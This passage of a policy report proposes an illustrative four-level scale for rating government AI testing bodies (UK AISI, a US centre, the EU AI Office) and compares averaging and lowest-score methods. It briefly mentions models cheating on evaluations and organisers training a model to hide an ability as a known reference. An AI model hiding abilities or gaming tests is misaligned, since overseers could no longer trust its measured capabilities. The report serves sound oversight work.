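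Setting the agreed value is the hard part. Chemists can use reference samples whose contents they know in advance, but nobody knows a frontier model's true success rate. If most of the bodies overlooked the same form of cheating, the one that caught it would look like the outlier. For some purposes, organisers could avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability, since they would then know what the testers should find.

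NIST, the parent agency of the US centre, already runs an accreditation programme for other kinds of laboratory.

### Earlier comparisons of AI institutes

Comparisons of AI testing bodies have so far described them without scoring them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo et al., 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, identifies a "first wave" made up of the British, American and Japanese institutes and compares them with similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. *AI Safety Institutes*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes all three first-wave institutes as technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

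Araujo called the study a simplified snapshot and expected it to date. Two of the three institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The classification still explains why the EU AI Office is so hard to rank beside the other two, since the office lacks the feature the group shared.

Nobody appears to have published a scored rating of government AI testing bodies by early December 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists founding dates, roles and funding in one table, which includes Singapore's setup funding ($37 million in 2022) but marks France's as "unclear". Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, compared the EU AI Office with the UK AISI to determine where they should collaborate, coordinate, only keep each other informed or stay separate.

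### An illustrative four-level scale

A scale for AI testing bodies can borrow WHO's four levels and its rule that missing evidence counts as failure. Each level includes the requirements of those before it:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Fewer than 20 staff | 20 to 99 staff | At least 100 technical staff and yearly funding | Publishes spending, vacancies and departures |
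| Computing | No known tests that need much of it | Runs long tests on frontier models | Publishes what computing it can draw on, and the token caps on its main tests | Shows whether scores were still rising at the cap |
| Access | Released models only | Occasional access to unreleased models | Regular access to several developers' unreleased models, with safeguards off | Publishes the share of launches tested and the dates of access |
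| Speed | No evaluation of its own | Irregular results, or most over a month after release | Most results within a month of release | Publishes dates for each stage of testing |
| Tools | No tools or contracts for tests | Uses others' software or commissions tests | Builds software and tests that outsiders adopt | Other bodies reproduce its results |
| Test quality | No published tests to check | Checks for cheating and faults | Checks every published result, with no serious security lapse in the past year | Passes outside review and comparison tests |
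| Powers | Voluntary agreements only | Can require information | Can require access and changes | Has used its powers to evaluate a model |

The following scores are an illustration, not an assessment, because they rest on public evidence alone. Nobody has visited the bodies or asked them to respond, as WHO would before giving a regulator a maturity level.

| Dimension | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
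|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | 3: over 100 technical staff, £66m a year | 2: about 33 staff, by estimate | 2: 36 staff in the enforcement unit |
| Computing | 3: priority use of public supercomputers, published caps | 2: thorough tests, but no public figure for its computing | 1: no known tests that need much |
| Access | 3: regular, often with safeguards off | 3: agreements with five developers, safeguards frequently off | 1: no known use of its right to access |
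| Speed | 3: most results within 25 days | 2: no known assessment of a new model since July | 1: only a joint exercise |
| Tools | 3: Inspect, which other testers use | 2: runs on Inspect, bought in DualChem | 2: contracts for tests |
| Test quality | 2: checks every published result, but had the July 2026 incident | 2: published its cheating rates, but not known to check every result | 1: nothing to check |
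| Powers | 1: none | 1: none | 3: can require access and changes |
| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **11** |

Several of these scores are arguable. The British score for access is too high if the institute missed most of the September launches. The rule on missing evidence lowers the American scores, because the centre may do good work that it can't publish. If confidential records justified one more level each for computing, speed and test quality, the centre's total would be 17, just below the British total.

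The scale also gives each body one score per dimension, although a body can be much better at testing for one risk than another. Most of the public evidence on the UK AISI concerns hacking. Scoring each risk separately, as accreditation covers particular tests, would be fairer but would need evidence that the bodies don't publish.

### Simple average, weighted average and lowest score

Dividing each total by seven gives an average of 2.57 for the UK AISI, 2.00 for the US centre and 1.57 for the EU AI Office. Every dimension counts equally, so the averages depend on a judgement about which dimensions to include. Five of the seven concern what a body has (money and staff, computing, access, tools and powers), and together they carry 71% of the weight. None of the seven measures influence on decisions.

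A weighted average makes the judgement explicit. The most contentious weight is the one for powers, because that is the only dimension in which the EU AI Office leads. If powers have a weight of w and the other six dimensions share the rest equally, then:

rating = w × powers + (1 − w) × average of the other six

The averages of the other six are 2.83 for the UK AISI, 2.17 for the US centre and 1.33 for the EU AI Office. The order of the three bodies changes as w rises:

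| Method | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average (w = 14%) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 1.57 | UK, US, EU |
| Weighted average, w = 35% | 2.19 | 1.76 | 1.92 | UK, EU, US |
| Weighted average, w = 50% | 1.92 | 1.58 | 2.17 | EU, UK, US |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tied |
| Lowest score, leaving out powers | 2 | 2 | 1 | UK and US tied, then EU |

The order changes at the weights where two bodies' ratings are equal. Let w be the weight on powers, where the EU AI Office is two levels ahead of both the US centre and the UK AISI. On everything else, it is 0.83 behind the US centre and 1.5 behind the UK AISI. It therefore draws level with the US centre when 2w = 0.83 × (1 − w), or w = 29%, and with the UK AISI when 2w = 1.5 × (1 − w), or w = 43%. The UK AISI stays ahead of the US centre whatever the weight, because it scores at least as high in every dimension.

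These crossing points shift if the scale discounts recent changes, as WHO does. The Commission's powers over AI models are a few months old, and multiplying their score by 0.75 reduces it from 3 to 2.25. The weight on powers must then be 40% for the EU AI Office to pass the US centre and 55% for it to pass the UK AISI.

All of these averages treat the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 2 to level 3, which the scale does not guarantee. If each level were worth twice the one before (1, 2, 4 and 8), the simple average would still put the UK AISI first and the EU AI Office last, but the Office would pass the US centre at a weight of 25% instead of 29%.

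Taking the lowest score avoids that assumption, since it needs only the order of the levels. But it discards most of the evidence. All three bodies get a 1, for opposite reasons. Even when the powers dimension is left out, the UK AISI ties with the US centre, although it scores higher in four of the six other dimensions.

The two methods also reward different improvements. If the UK AISI went a year without a serious security lapse, its test quality score would rise to 3 and its average by 0.14. Publishing its spending, vacancies and departures would be far easier and would raise the average by the same amount. If the rating were instead the lowest score, leaving out powers, publishing those figures would not change it, while the better test quality score would raise it from 2 to 3. A government that wanted to use the rating to improve a body, and not just to compare it with others, would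 have good reason to prefer the lowest score.

### When strength can't make up for weakness

Averaging the dimension scores assumes that strength in one dimension can compensate for weakness in another, which is true of some dimensions. Good tools and contractors partly make up for a small staff, and voluntary cooperation can substitute for legal powers while it lasts.

Other weaknesses limit the value of a body's strengths. More staff or computing does little for a body that lacks access to models or sound tests. Poor security is worse, because running more tests without adequate controls creates more chances to harm outsiders. WHO's rule, in which the lowest score sets the limit, is sensible in these cases.

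Which dimensions set the limit depends on what someone needs the body to do. The table takes the lowest score among the dimensions that each task can't do without:

| Task | Essential dimensions | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test many new models quickly | Money and staff, computing, speed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tell ministers what an unreleased model can do | Access, test quality | 2 | 2 | 1 |
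| Make a developer fix a dangerous model | Test quality, powers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The UK AISI clearly leads on the first task and ties with the US centre on the second. None of the three bodies can be relied on for the third task, because none has both a record of testing and the power to require fixes.

A partnership could do better than any of them alone. The UK AISI's score of 2 for test quality and the EU AI Office's 3 for powers would together give 2 on that task. This is a stronger argument for the cooperation that Thurnherr and colleagues studied than any ranking of the two. It is unclear whether the Commission would choose a foreign government's laboratory as one of the independent experts it can appoint, and whether developers would keep volunteering their models to a laboratory that helped enforce the law against them.
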